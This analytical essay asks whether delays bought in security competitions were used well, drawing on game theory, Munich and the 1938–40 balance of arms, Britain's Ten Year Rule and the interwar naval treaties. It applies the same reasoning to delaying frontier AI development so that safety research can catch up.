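# Was Time Bought in Security Competitions Used Well?

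## What it means to buy time and how to judge the result

Buying time means deliberately delaying a contest or a risky activity, at some sacrifice, in order to prepare. Governments have done it before wars they expected, diplomats have written it into arms treaties, and biologists have suspended their own experiments while they worked out how to run them safely. Those who buy time nearly always promise to come out of the delay stronger or safer. People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) now make that promise too, so it matters how well others kept it in the past.

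A state may hand over territory or abandon an ally to buy time. A laboratory that buys time by stopping work may lose skills, revenue or its lead over competitors.

### Three forms of bought time

In a *negotiated pause*, rivals agree on the delay, as when five naval powers agreed at Washington in 1922 to build almost no new battleships for ten years. A *moratorium* is a declared suspension of one kind of work by one or more parties, usually meant to be temporary. In 1974, for example, a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. *Stalling* means prolonging talks or making concessions to put off a confrontation, without an agreed pause. On one reading, Britain was stalling when it conceded the Sudetenland to Germany at Munich in 1938.

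These forms of delay overlap, since two rivals who each declare a moratorium have something close to an unsigned treaty. For a planner, the useful difference is how the delay ends. A treaty has terms and usually an end date, a moratorium lasts until the people who declared it change their minds, and a stall lasts until the other side loses patience.

Some delays happen without anyone buying them, as when the winter is too hard for a campaign or the rival runs out of money. An actor can use such a delay well or waste it, but it gave up nothing to get it, so there is no trade to judge. Sabotage and denial slow a rival directly. The Stuxnet malware wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, and whoever wrote it gained even if they did nothing with the extra months. Buying time usually leaves the rival free to prepare as well, so any judgment of the result has to count what the rival did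 with the time.

### Why a rival would grant a delay

A state that asks for time is admitting that it needs some, which ought to make its rival reluctant. Rivals agree all the same.

Sometimes both sides expect to gain from a delay. They cannot both pull ahead of each other, but they may want the time for different things. One may want to finish its air defenses, and the other to absorb territory it has just received. Both may also gain by avoiding the waste of fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, starts from the observation that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would usually leave both better off.

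In other cases one side misjudges. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), describes how Russia and Japan exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria through 1903. Russian leaders refused any real compromise because they believed Japan would not dare attack, so they had little reason to mind a few more months of talks. Japan, which had much better intelligence, attacked in February 1904. Japan's own leaders disagreed about what time was worth. The chief of staff put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately, while the navy asked for two more weeks to even the odds at sea.

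The remaining possibility is that both sides fear racing more than waiting. Joe Carlsmith, an essayist on AI risk who works at the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Two countries can each rush to build an AI far more capable than any human. The risk of human extinction is 50 percent if your country gets there first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You do better to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may well not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so mutual restraint can hold without an enforcer. Carlsmith adds that this reasoning fails if one player does not believe in the danger, because that player will rush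 whatever the other does.

### The commitment problem

Suppose that A is the weaker side and will grow stronger during the delay. A can promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but B can foresee that A will have every reason to break the promise once it is strong, and that no authority above states can enforce it. This inability of a growing power to make a credible promise is called the *commitment problem*.

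The problem leads to *preventive war*, in which a declining state attacks while its odds are still good. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects a later attack. This can happen without either side being greedy or misinformed. Even if both agree on who is rising and how fast, and both want to avoid a war, the declining state may still do better by fighting now.

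How large must the shift be? Let *d* be the fraction of the prize that war destroys, and let Δ be the increase in A's chance of winning a war if B lets the delay run. In Powell's model, if both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, B prefers to fight at once when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is what B loses by letting A grow, and the right side is what the war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, B breaks even when delay raises A's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. Suppose B would win today with a probability of 60 percent. Fighting now then gives B, on average, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the prize. If delay raises A's chance from 40 to 50 percent, A can later insist on 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. That leaves B with 0.60, so B waits. If delay raises A's chance to 80 percent, A can later insist on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. That would leave B with 0.36, so B attacks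 now.

A buyer who plans to grow quickly and openly should expect the rival to cut the delay short. The buyer can instead grow more slowly, hide the growth and risk the consequences of discovery, or give away some of the new strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains, which gave them less reason to attack it.

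Buying time with concessions can raise the same problem. Land and bases are sources of power, so ceding them now weakens a state's position later. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. One of its main reasons was that it could not trust him not to use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. Powell's calculations suggest that most small concessions are less dangerous. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a single concession has to shift the probability of victory by at least 25 percentage points before war becomes certain in Powell's model. Ceding a mountain barrier might have that large an effect, unlike ceding a strip of farmland.

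History fits the theory only loosely. German leaders in 1914 did fear the growth of Russian power, but Fearon concludes that this made Berlin more willing to risk war and did not produce the war by itself. Monteiro and Debs (2018) raise a harder problem in *An Economic Theory of War*. In the standard models, a rising state wants peace so that its relative power can grow, but Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War as weak and rising states. A planner can use the models to decide what to watch, which is the size and speed of the shift in power compared with the cost of fighting, but not to determine whether a particular rival will stay at peace.

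### Three tests of use

The most obvious way to judge a delay is to compare the two sides before and after it. *Relative gain* is

own growth − rival's growth − price of the delay.

In an invented case, rivals A and B both start with a strength of 100. When the delay ends, A has 160, which is more than the 150 it needs to defend itself, and B has 180. A has grown by 60 and B by 80, so A's relative gain is −20 even if A lost nothing else by delaying.

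An actor makes a *threshold gain* if the delay brings it up to the level it needs for a specific task, whatever the rival does. A made such a gain, since it could not defend itself at the start and now can, with 10 to spare. The delay therefore produced a threshold gain but no relative gain, and which result counts depends on what A has to do. If A must defeat B in the open field, its position has worsened, but if it only has to hold a coastline, the delay may have saved it.

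The losses A accepts to gain time can overturn both results. Suppose A bought the delay by abandoning an ally whose army was worth 15 points to it. Its relative gain falls to −35 and its usable strength to 145, which is below the threshold. Each loss should be counted only once. If A surrendered a province whose factories helped B reach 180, B's growth already includes that part of the loss. Some losses, such as a damaged reputation for loyalty, cannot be converted into units of strength. It is better to list them beside the sum than to invent a number.

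Threshold gain is also easy to abuse. Anyone can claim afterwards that the level they reached was the level they needed, so a planner should write down the required level before the delay begins. That level may also depend on the rival more than it first seemed. The number of fighter aircraft a country needs depends on how many bombers it faces, and 160 is not enough if B's growth raises A's requirement to 170.

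A third test compares *use with what was feasible*. Suppose A's factories, budget and trained people would have let it reach 180. It could have grown by 80 but grew by 60, so it used three quarters of its opportunity, and full use would have left it level with B. Only this test measures the effort itself, since a state that made little effort can pass the other tests if its rival does badly. It is also the hardest to carry out, because nobody can observe growth that did not happen. The best evidence usually comes from idle factories, budget requests that a finance ministry turned down, and plans that officials drew up at the time and shelved.

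### Intent, use and benefit

Arguments about bought time often run three questions together. Did the leaders intend to buy time? Did they use it? Did it help?

The long dispute over British policy toward Nazi Germany is largely about intent. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain appeased Germany primarily to buy time to rearm. In their account, British leaders believed that the military balance had already shifted toward Germany by 1936 and that rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) disputed this in *Correspondence*. *When states appease* argues instead that Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain appeased Germany to reconcile the demand for security with his party's domestic goals.

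Britain's reasons for making concessions do not settle whether it used the resulting time well. Even if the domestic explanation is right, the concessions gave British factories months in which they could build aircraft. Ripsman and Levy could also be right about Britain's intent without the factories having delivered. Cabinet papers and diaries are evidence of intent, while budgets and production figures are evidence of use. To judge whether the delay helped, the historian has to compare the confrontation that came with the one that would have come earlier, using figures for both sides at both dates.

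### Why a safety delay is mainly a threshold case

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Laboratories build these models with large amounts of computing power (compute). *Capabilities research* makes AI systems more capable by training stronger models and finding better ways to train them. *Alignment research* tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats alignment research as one part of safety research, along with testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. All this work competes for the same chips. In the scenario that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a laboratory at full speed puts half of its compute into capabilities research and 5 percent into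 safety research. AI models also do part of the research, so capabilities research speeds up as the models improve.

Time bought in an arms race is used to outpace the rival's arsenal, but a safety delay is partly used to outpace the growth of AI capability itself, including that of the laboratory's own next model. In an earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith calls the most powerful systems a developer has built so far its "capability frontier", and the most powerful systems it could build safely its "safety range". The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research extends the range, and restraint holds the frontier still in the meantime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have less time to make safety progress with systems at any given level of capability.

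This is a threshold that rises as models improve. Safety knowledge could grow faster than capability for a year and still fall short of what the next model requires. The more usual wording obscures this. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, describes safety research that "keeps pace" with capabilities, which sounds like a comparison of how fast the two advance.

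In Gan's worked example, a regulator sets a ceiling on the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI. Without any protective work, the chance for the final model in the scenario is about 57 times that ceiling. Reaching the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings of the risk. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute in safety research, so the laboratory needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay. It can therefore reach the ceiling only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. The scenario rests on forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured that productivity. A pause also removes only the risk of moving to a stronger model, since the models already in use can still do harm.

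Rivals matter here because the 12 months represent the lead that a country can use up before a competitor catches up. Relative gain thus limits how long the delay can last, and the threshold determines whether that is long enough. Current proposals to slow AI differ on how much time is enough. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, expects in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

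## Comparing both sides before and after: Britain and Germany, 1938 to 1940

At Munich, on September 30, 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany annex the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking borderland where Czechoslovakia had built its fortifications. Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939 and invaded Poland on September 1. Britain and France declared war two days later, but their armies did little fighting until Germany attacked in the west on May 10, 1940. France fell within six weeks. That summer the Royal Air Force (RAF) defeated the German air force, the Luftwaffe, in the Battle of Britain.

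Britain had eleven months between the Munich Agreement and the declaration of war, and eight more before Germany attacked in the west. Writers who defend the agreement usually count the fighter aircraft Britain built in that time, while critics of the agreement count the German army's new divisions. A fair comparison covers both countries at the time of Munich, at the outbreak of war and at the attack in the west.

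### What Britain built

British ministers most feared a "knock-out blow", a mass bombing of London in the first days of a war. After Munich they asked the armed services what they lacked, and Postan (1952), in *From Peace to War, October 1938 to June 1940*, part of the official history of the war, gives the answers. Britain had 44 of the 352 modern heavy anti-aircraft guns it had planned, 1,430 of 4,128 searchlights, and 140 of 450 barrage balloons, whose cables kept bombers from flying low. Of thirty operational fighter squadrons, one had Spitfires, five were still converting to Hurricanes, and the rest flew older types. Grimwood (1996), in *Aftermath of Munich*, adds that the Spitfire squadron was untrained and short of aircraft, and that the Hurricanes' guns would not fire above 15,000 feet.

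A year later the RAF had ten Spitfire and sixteen Hurricane squadrons. Radar, which at the time of Munich covered little more than the approaches to the Thames, now covered most of Britain. British factories delivered 7,940 aircraft in 1939, up from 2,827 in 1938, while German output rose from 5,235 to 8,295. By September 1939 the two countries were building aircraft at about the same rate. More than half of the British aircraft were trainers and miscellaneous types, but British output from October 1938 to August 1939 included about 1,020 fighters.

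Little of this growth came from decisions Britain took after Munich. The military historian Williamson Murray (2014) points out that the Cabinet ordered more fighters only by stretching a two-year contract to three years, which did nothing to speed up production. The aircraft came mainly from a program for 12,000 machines that was five months old at the time of Munich and had about 90 percent of its output still to come. The delay helped the RAF so much because the designs, factories and orders already existed. An eleven-month delay in 1935 would have yielded no modern fighters, because neither the Spitfire nor the Hurricane was ready for production.

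The army started much later. Under a policy called "limited liability", Britain meant to leave most of the land fighting to its allies, and in September 1938 it had supplies for barely two divisions in France. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain resisted a larger army until February 1939, when ministers had begun to fear a German invasion of the Netherlands. After German troops entered Prague in March, Britain promised France an army of 32 divisions, and in April it introduced its first peacetime conscription. Chamberlain had held back because he expected the trade unions to stop cooperating with rearmament, but no wave of strikes followed.

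A larger army also needed an industry to equip it. Critics had long called for a Ministry of Supply to sort out competing orders, but Chamberlain thought it would lose him the goodwill of industrialists. He gave way when he learned that firms were waiting 50 to 60 weeks for machine tools, the lathes and presses used to make weapons. The government announced the ministry in April 1939 and opened it on August 1, a month before the war. With that wait, a tool ordered in the week of the announcement would have arrived between April and June 1940, about when Germany attacked France. In the summer of 1939, the regular infantry divisions had only 144 of their 240 anti-tank guns. In the eleven months after Munich, industry delivered 125 cruiser and infantry tanks, the heavier British models.

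### What Germany took and built

Germany was less ready in 1938 than British ministers believed. In Murray's account, it had three armored (panzer) divisions, all with light tanks, and little more than half of the Luftwaffe's combat aircraft were fit to fly. The navy had three pocket battleships and a few submarines. Rearmament had nearly exhausted the country's foreign currency, so by October many arms firms were using emergency stockpiles. In January 1939 Hitler cut the armed forces' allocations of steel by 30 percent, copper by 20 percent and aluminum by 47 percent.

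The occupation of the Czech lands two months later relieved much of this strain. Germany gained the Skoda works and other arms firms, which together employed about 150,000 people. It took 18,500 tons of copper, and in the summer it pressed the Czech national bank into moving 809,984 ounces of gold from London to Berlin. The Czech army's stores held 469 tanks, more than 40,000 machine guns and about a million rifles, according to a HistoryNet essay on the alternatives to Munich. Some of the Czech tanks were better than most German ones, and three of the ten panzer divisions that attacked France in 1940 used Czech tanks.

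This equipment could have armed more German divisions than it did. Grimwood says that there was enough for 15 infantry divisions, and HistoryNet says 30 in theory. Murray names four infantry divisions that received it, plus those of the Waffen SS, the Nazi party's own army. An earlier book of his, quoted by HistoryNet, says that about ten divisions received some or all of their arms from Czech stocks. Germany sold much of the rest to Balkan countries for hard currency, which it badly needed.

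Germany also wasted some of its time. Two weeks after Munich, Hermann Göring announced that the Luftwaffe would grow fivefold, which was far beyond what German industry could do. Grimwood, drawing on the economic historian Richard Overy, writes that aircraft makers relied on traditional methods and squandered material, and that officers interfered at every stage of production. In August 1939 Germany still had no plan for mobilizing its aircraft industry in wartime. But its pact with Moscow that month eased the problem of supply by promising raw materials that a British naval blockade could not stop.

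### The balance sheet

These are the main figures for the three dates.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 | May 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British fighters delivered in the month | 40 | 93 | 325 |
| All British aircraft delivered in the month | 326 | 781 | 1,279 |
| German aircraft built per month (average for the year) | 436 | 691 | 854 |
| German first-line aircraft | 2,847 (August) | 3,609 | 4,119 (June) |
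| British divisions available for France | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| German panzer divisions | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Czech divisions on the Allied side | 30 to 35 | 0 | 0 |

Relative gain on land can be worked out from these and a few other numbers. According to Pischedda (2022), in *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*, Germany added 32 divisions between the spring of 1938 and the summer of 1939, while the French army hardly grew. Britain added two to its force for the Continent. Britain and France also lost the Czech army, which HistoryNet puts at 30 divisions and Postan at 35. The relative gain is therefore

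2 − 32 − 35 = −65 divisions,

or −60 with the lower Czech figure. German growth already includes the captured Czech weapons.

This sum is crude, but no plausible correction makes the result positive. Some of the German divisions formed before Munich, so the loss during the delay itself was smaller. Poland was uncommitted in 1938 but an ally in September 1939, and its army made up for much of the loss of the Czech army, though only for the five weeks it survived.

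The same comparison gives a different result for air power. Britain's yearly output of aircraft rose by 5,113 between 1938 and 1939 and Germany's by 3,060, a relative gain for Britain of about 2,000 aircraft a year. The size of the air forces is harder to compare. Pischedda calculates from two other histories that the Luftwaffe's total stock of aircraft grew by 179 percent in the year after Munich, and the RAF's by 91 percent. Postan's figures for German first-line aircraft, those serving in combat units, rose by only 27 percent over nearly the same period, so the two counts evidently cover different things. If planners do not choose a unit of measurement before a delay begins, each side can later choose the one that suits its argument.

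The best case for Munich is that it gave Britain time to reach the level of air defence it needed to survive. In the summer of 1940 Britain had to stop the Luftwaffe from winning control of the air over southern England, and it did so with radar and Spitfires that it had mostly lacked in 1938. On this view, Germany's faster growth on land hardly matters, because the German army could not cross the Channel without control of the air.

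In a letter of May 16, 1940, Hugh Dowding, the head of RAF Fighter Command, reminded the Air Ministry that by its last estimate Britain needed 52 fighter squadrons for its defense. He had the equivalent of 36 left, because the others had gone to France. The estimate assumed that German bombers would have to fly from Germany, too far for their own fighters to escort them. By the end of June Germany held the French coast, and its fighters could just reach London. The delay had given Britain more fighters, but in the same months Germany had acquired Czech tanks that helped it take the French coast, which increased the number of fighters Britain needed.

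Britain also left some of its opportunity unused, much more so in the army than in the air. Postan judges that by 1939 aircraft production had already stretched the industry as far as peacetime conditions allowed. Army production had not reached that limit. Murray finds only minimal increases in defense spending in the six months after Munich. The navy, for example, received money for twenty escort vessels, a few minesweepers and some dredging. Grimwood thinks Britain could have drawn much earlier on Canada's vehicle industry, which had built 207,000 vehicles in 1937. The Treasury worried about its reserves of Canadian dollars and was reluctant to pay for new factories there before a war.

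Restraint also had a military purpose. Ministers expected to win a long war by outlasting Germany, and for that they would need foreign currency and a sound economy. In *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*, Peden argues that the effort to balance rearmament against economic risk in the defense review of 1937–38 was crucial for Britain. That argument is reasonable for the total budget, but it does less to explain why the government put off creating a Ministry of Supply, which would have helped it get more weapons for the same money.

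Grimwood goes further and suggests that a better-equipped British army might have prolonged the Battle of France or even won it. Two British tank battalions did briefly hold up Erwin Rommel's panzer division near Arras on May 21, 1940. But France alone had about 3,000 tanks against Germany's 2,400, and lost. A few hundred more British tanks would have helped only if the Allies had used them better than the ones they had.

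### The war of 1938

A before-and-after account leaves out what would have happened without the delay. If Britain and France had refused Hitler's terms, he would probably have attacked Czechoslovakia in October 1938. The argument about Munich is largely about how that war would have gone.

Murray's argument depends on the Czechs inflicting heavy losses on the German army before being defeated. According to HistoryNet, they had 19 active and 11 reserve divisions against 37 active German ones, and they would have fought in mountains, behind fortifications, with modern equipment. A hard campaign would have worn down Germany's few panzer divisions and probably destroyed many of the weapons that Germany later captured intact. Germany would then have faced a winter under blockade without Soviet supplies. Its oil stocks were almost gone, and Romania had indicated in late September that it was about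 to stop exports. In the spring of 1939 the German army would have been too weak to break through in France, and a long war of attrition would have favored the Allies.

Murray's version requires little of the French or the RAF. The French would only have had to stay in the war and hold their own frontier, not attack Germany. The Luftwaffe's fighters could not have reached London from bases in Germany, and its bombers were highly vulnerable without escort. One Luftwaffe staff officer thought that it could inflict no more than pinpricks on Britain.

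For the defenders of Munich to be right, several things would have had to go well for Germany in sequence. Czech resistance would have had to collapse quickly and leave the arms works undamaged. That was possible, since nearly a quarter of Czechoslovakia's population was German and the annexation of Austria in March 1938 had exposed its southern frontier. Germany would then have had to defeat France, or frighten it into a settlement, before Britain had built its air defenses. German fighters and bombers could only then have flown from airfields near the Channel against one untrained Spitfire squadron and five squadrons still learning to fly Hurricanes.

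Germany would have had difficulty defeating France in 1938. Murray judges that ten panzer divisions only just broke through the French defenses in the Ardennes in May 1940, and in 1938 Germany had three. A French political collapse is easier to imagine than a military one. In September 1939, with most of the German army in Poland, French troops advanced a few miles into the Saar and then withdrew, which casts doubt on how firmly France would have fought for the Czechs. Britain was also less united in 1938 than a year later, and every Dominion except New Zealand opposed taking a stand. The delay won the Dominions' support, which should be counted as a gain even though it can't be measured in divisions.

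Hitler might also have backed down and waited. HistoryNet argues that he could not have rearmed to the level of 1939 and 1940 without the Czech factories, gold and weapons. If he had waited, Britain would have had its extra year while Germany went without those resources. The same essay argues that war was more likely, because Hitler wanted to fight and had a detailed plan ready.

Murray has the better case on the military evidence, but it is much less clear that British ministers should have seen this at the time. They believed Germany was building 600 military aircraft a month when it was building 436, and they greatly overestimated the damage bombing could do. Record (2005) warns in *Appeasement Reconsidered* that hindsight distorts such judgments, and lists many constraints on British and French leaders, including memories of the First World War and British commitments in Asia and the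 Mediterranean. But a week before the Munich agreement, Britain's Chiefs of Staff wrote that they were confident of the final outcome of a war, though they expected no quick results.

### What British leaders thought they were buying

Ripsman and Levy argue that Chamberlain's government appeased Germany mainly to buy time to rearm before an expected war. They distinguish this from two other kinds of appeasement, in which a state makes concessions to settle a rival's grievances for good or to free itself to face a more dangerous enemy. Barros, Imlay and Resnick disputed their buying-time thesis.

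Christopher Layne, whose account Pischedda summarizes, agrees that Chamberlain was buying time but thinks he hoped to make Britain strong enough to avoid a war altogether. In this account, bombers would threaten Germany with unacceptable damage and air defenses would rule out a quick German victory, so Hitler would have to negotiate. This changes what the delay was supposed to achieve, because a government that hopes to deter an attack needs only enough force to make the attacker's likely losses look too high, not enough to win a war.

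*When states appease* emphasizes two domestic goals, the economic recovery and the Conservative Party's standing with working-class voters. It cites a Cabinet decision of March 1936 that rearmament must not restrict social services, and Peden's finding that Britain rearmed to deter Germany and did not prepare for war at any particular date.

Chamberlain's words after Munich are hard to reconcile with the idea that he was buying time for a war he expected. Four days after German troops entered Prague, he wrote to his sister that he never accepted that war was inevitable. Grimwood concludes that he meant to prevent war, not merely postpone it. In an interview with History Hit (2019), the historian Tim Bouverie says that when Foreign Secretary Halifax and others urged Chamberlain to speed up rearmament, he refused on the grounds that he had brought back peace.

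His government's purchases are better evidence than his letters. In November 1938 the Cabinet approved 3,700 more fighters and ordered half of them at once. It rejected a plan to concentrate on heavy bombers as too expensive, and it referred the question of a larger army to a committee. A government that expected to fight Germany within a year or two would hardly have left the army until last. These choices fit a leader who wanted to make Britain hard to attack at a price the economy could bear. They match Layne's account on air defense and the domestic explanation on cost. Ripsman and Levy may still be right about the decade as a whole, since their argument begins years before Munich.

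Appeasement was more than one man's policy. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British rearmament, finds that the Chiefs of Staff largely supported it. He describes British strategy as essentially one of isolation from the Continent until the last few months before the war.

Whatever the motive, the Cabinet never compared how strong Britain and Germany would each be after a delay, which is the comparison a state buying time most needs to make. Pischedda blames "competition neglect", the tendency to think about one's own future strength and forget that the competitor's will change too. At a Cabinet meeting on March 22, 1938, a minister not named in the minutes conceded that Britain was short of aircraft and guns, but asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" He argued that within a couple of years Germany might use the resources of eastern Europe to overcome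 its weakness in a long war. His colleagues replied that in two years the RAF would have modern aircraft and the anti-aircraft defenses modern weapons, but they did not discuss what Germany would have.

British officials had the information to make this comparison. In February 1937 British intelligence estimated that the German army would grow by 15 divisions a year. A British air plan of October 1937 aimed to reach by the summer of 1941 the strength that Germany would probably have in late 1938. The minister responsible for coordinating defense did not ask the Chiefs of Staff how the balance would change if Germany absorbed Czechoslovakia without a fight until September 16, 1938. They had not finished their study when Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement two weeks later.

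Competition neglect may be only part of the explanation. If ministers cared mostly about surviving the first air raids, it made sense to ask whether Britain's defenses would be ready, whatever happened to the balance of armies. But they also needed to know whether their concessions would make the raids heavier. Giving up Czechoslovakia made a German victory in France more likely, and with it the air attack they feared most.

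### The quiet months as a second delay

Britain and France made a similar bet when war came. In the spring of 1939 their staffs had agreed on a strategy for a long war, in which they would avoid major operations until their strength matched Germany's. They assumed that they would gain more from delay than Germany would. The British Cabinet planned for a three-year war, with 20 divisions ready by September 1940 and 32 by September 1941. This strategy meant leaving Poland to fight alone.

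Hitler ordered an attack in the west for November 1939, then postponed it repeatedly, largely because of bad weather. The delays gave the Allies time he had not meant to give them. Although the Allies had chosen to wait, Germany got much of its extra preparation only because of these unplanned delays.

Britain used the winter well in the air. Its factories delivered about 1,180 fighters between September 1939 and April 1940, more than in the eleven months before the war. The army's plans barely changed. In September Winston Churchill, who had just joined the Cabinet, proposed to equip at least 40 divisions within a year and 55 within two. The Ministry of Supply answered that it could equip at most 20 in the first year. The Cabinet kept 55 divisions as a distant aim but authorized the ministry to arrange supplies for only 32, and the Treasury refused to pay for the factories needed to supply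 more. In February the Cabinet raised the working target to 36 divisions but postponed the date, so in Postan's judgment the scale of rearmament did not grow. Supplies were short, but the requests that the Cabinet and the Treasury turned down suggest that Britain could have done more.

The German army spent the winter retraining. Although it had beaten Poland in five weeks, its high command collected critical reports from the units that had fought there. The units reported hesitant infantry attacks, poor march discipline, and officers who had lost control of their troops under fire. The army based a training program on these reports and drilled its divisions in it until the spring. It also increased its panzer divisions from six to ten by converting its four light motorized divisions.

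The Allied armies trained much less. Many French reserve divisions spent the winter building fortifications, including those near Sedan, where the Germans would break through. British troops dug trenches and built pillboxes along the Belgian border. In the spring Britain sent three more Territorial divisions, made up of part-time soldiers and new recruits, to work as laborers behind the front. They had few heavy weapons and little training, and within weeks some were facing German tanks. Bernard Montgomery's 3rd Division was one exception. It repeatedly rehearsed the move into Belgium that it would have to make and the retreat that might follow. But no Allied command put its whole army through anything like the German program.

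Both sides also changed their plans. Hitler first ordered an offensive with its main attack in central Belgium, where the Allies expected it. By late February 1940 German planners had moved the main attack south to the Ardennes, which the French held thinly. In March the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, took one of his best armies out of reserve and assigned it to advance quickly into the Netherlands, at the far end of the line. When the panzer divisions crossed the Meuse at Sedan in May, he had no reserve left that could stop them.

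## Paying for preparation during the delay: three interwar cases

When Britain began to rearm in the mid-1930s, it had modern fighters close to production and almost no modern tanks. That difference dates from the 1920s, when the armed services had plenty of time and little money. Turning time into military strength requires voting funds, keeping skilled people employed and training the forces, which governments are least inclined to do when they see no enemy.

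### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed services to plan on the assumption that the Empire would not fight a great war for the next ten years. This Ten Year Rule is a useful comparison for cases in which states bought time, because Britain only assumed that it had time.

At first the rule had a fixed end date, 1929. In July 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, persuaded the government's defense committee to make it renew automatically. *Introductory*, the first chapter of Postan's official history, quotes the new formula: "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". From then on, the earliest war the services could plan for was always ten years away. The government dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan's attack on Manchuria.

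British defense spending fell from about £766 million in 1919–20 to £103 million in 1932–33, mostly because of demobilization after the First World War. *Interwar*, a chapter on the British and Commonwealth armies, rejects the popular view that Britain disarmed. Spending was stable after 1923, falling by only 10 percent between 1924–25 and 1932–33. As a share of the economy, it was not much lower in the mid-1920s than before 1914.

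But little of this money bought weapons. Postan puts spending on arms and military stores at about £23 million a year, roughly a fifth of the total. The army spent £2 million of its roughly £40 million a year on weapons and stores. The total budget was stable for a decade, so it did not show that the equipment was wearing out.

By 1934 Vickers-Armstrong was the only full-scale armaments firm left, compared with at least four in 1913. The Woolwich arsenal employed fewer than 7,000 people, down from 65,000 in 1918, and the shipbuilding workforce had halved since the early 1920s. In 1936 the army had 375 tanks and officially classed 304 as obsolete. Hardly anyone outside Vickers-Armstrong was designing tanks, so the army did not even have a design for a modern heavy tank that it could order.

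The aircraft industry was nearly as poor, and at one point Westland made stainless steel beer barrels to stay in business. But the Air Ministry shared its few orders among about sixteen firms to keep their design teams together, which nobody did for tanks. The aircraft firms could not learn mass production this way, but they could still design a Hurricane or a Spitfire when the ministry wanted a modern fighter.

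Churchill meant the Ten Year Rule to hold back mass production, not new ideas, and the army was free to experiment. In the early 1930s it had a design for a modern anti-tank gun, but it did not place the first order until December 1935, 45 months after the government dropped the rule. Manufacture took another 16 months, and the army received the first guns in April 1937.

Dropping the rule released no money at first. The 1932–33 financial year, which began a few weeks later, had the lowest budget of the period. A committee on the worst deficiencies started work only in November 1933, and the Cabinet approved the first large rearmament program in early 1936. In *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, his next chapter, Postan explains that officials feared heavy military spending would stifle the recovery from the Depression, although many workers and factories were idle. Ministers also hoped that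 a show of strength would deter Hitler, so at first they put front-line aircraft, which looked impressive on paper, ahead of reserves and new factories.

Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, argues that the rule had little effect. The slow start to rearmament after the rule ended in 1932 supports that view, since the Treasury found other reasons to refuse money. Officials' memories of the First World War also mattered. According to *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, they remembered ordinary firms mass-producing weapons, so they saw specialist arms makers as less important. The rule probably did most harm after 1928, because it left the services with no deadline against which they could show they were behind.

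Historians also disagree about how well the British army used its time to think. Aspects of History's *The Decline of the British Army Between the Wars* argues that the army lost the fighting methods that had won the battles of 1918. *Interwar* argues instead that the army issued four editions of its main field manual between the wars, while Germany issued two, and that its senior officers were well educated and had studied war on the Continent for years. Both can be right, since an army can write sensible tank doctrine without having enough tanks to practice it.

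### The naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted most battleship construction for ten years and fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Japan accepted the lower ratio in return for a ban on new fortifications across much of the Pacific, including at the American bases in the Philippines and Guam. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan then refused to renew the limits.

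The United States did not build all the ships the treaties allowed. Barrett (2005), in *An Analysis of the Causal Factors Behind the United States Navy's Warship-Building*, writes that Congress authorized no ships during Herbert Hoover's four years as president. By 1933 the fleet was 150,000 tons below its treaty limits, and 288 of its 372 ships were over age. The navy's plan for a war with Japan required about 317 warships to sail from Pearl Harbor, but fewer than 200 were in commission.

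The navy used the time better in working out how to fight. The treaty would have forced it to scrap two unfinished battle cruisers, so it turned them into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The ban on fortifying bases left it with a harder problem: how to cross the Pacific and fight with no secure harbor at the far end. In the mid-1920s the navy planned a quick dash to the Philippines. When officers tested this in war games, the fleet lost too many ships on the way, so they added supply stops. By 1933 they had turned the dash into a campaign to capture islands one after another, much like the one the navy fought ten years later.

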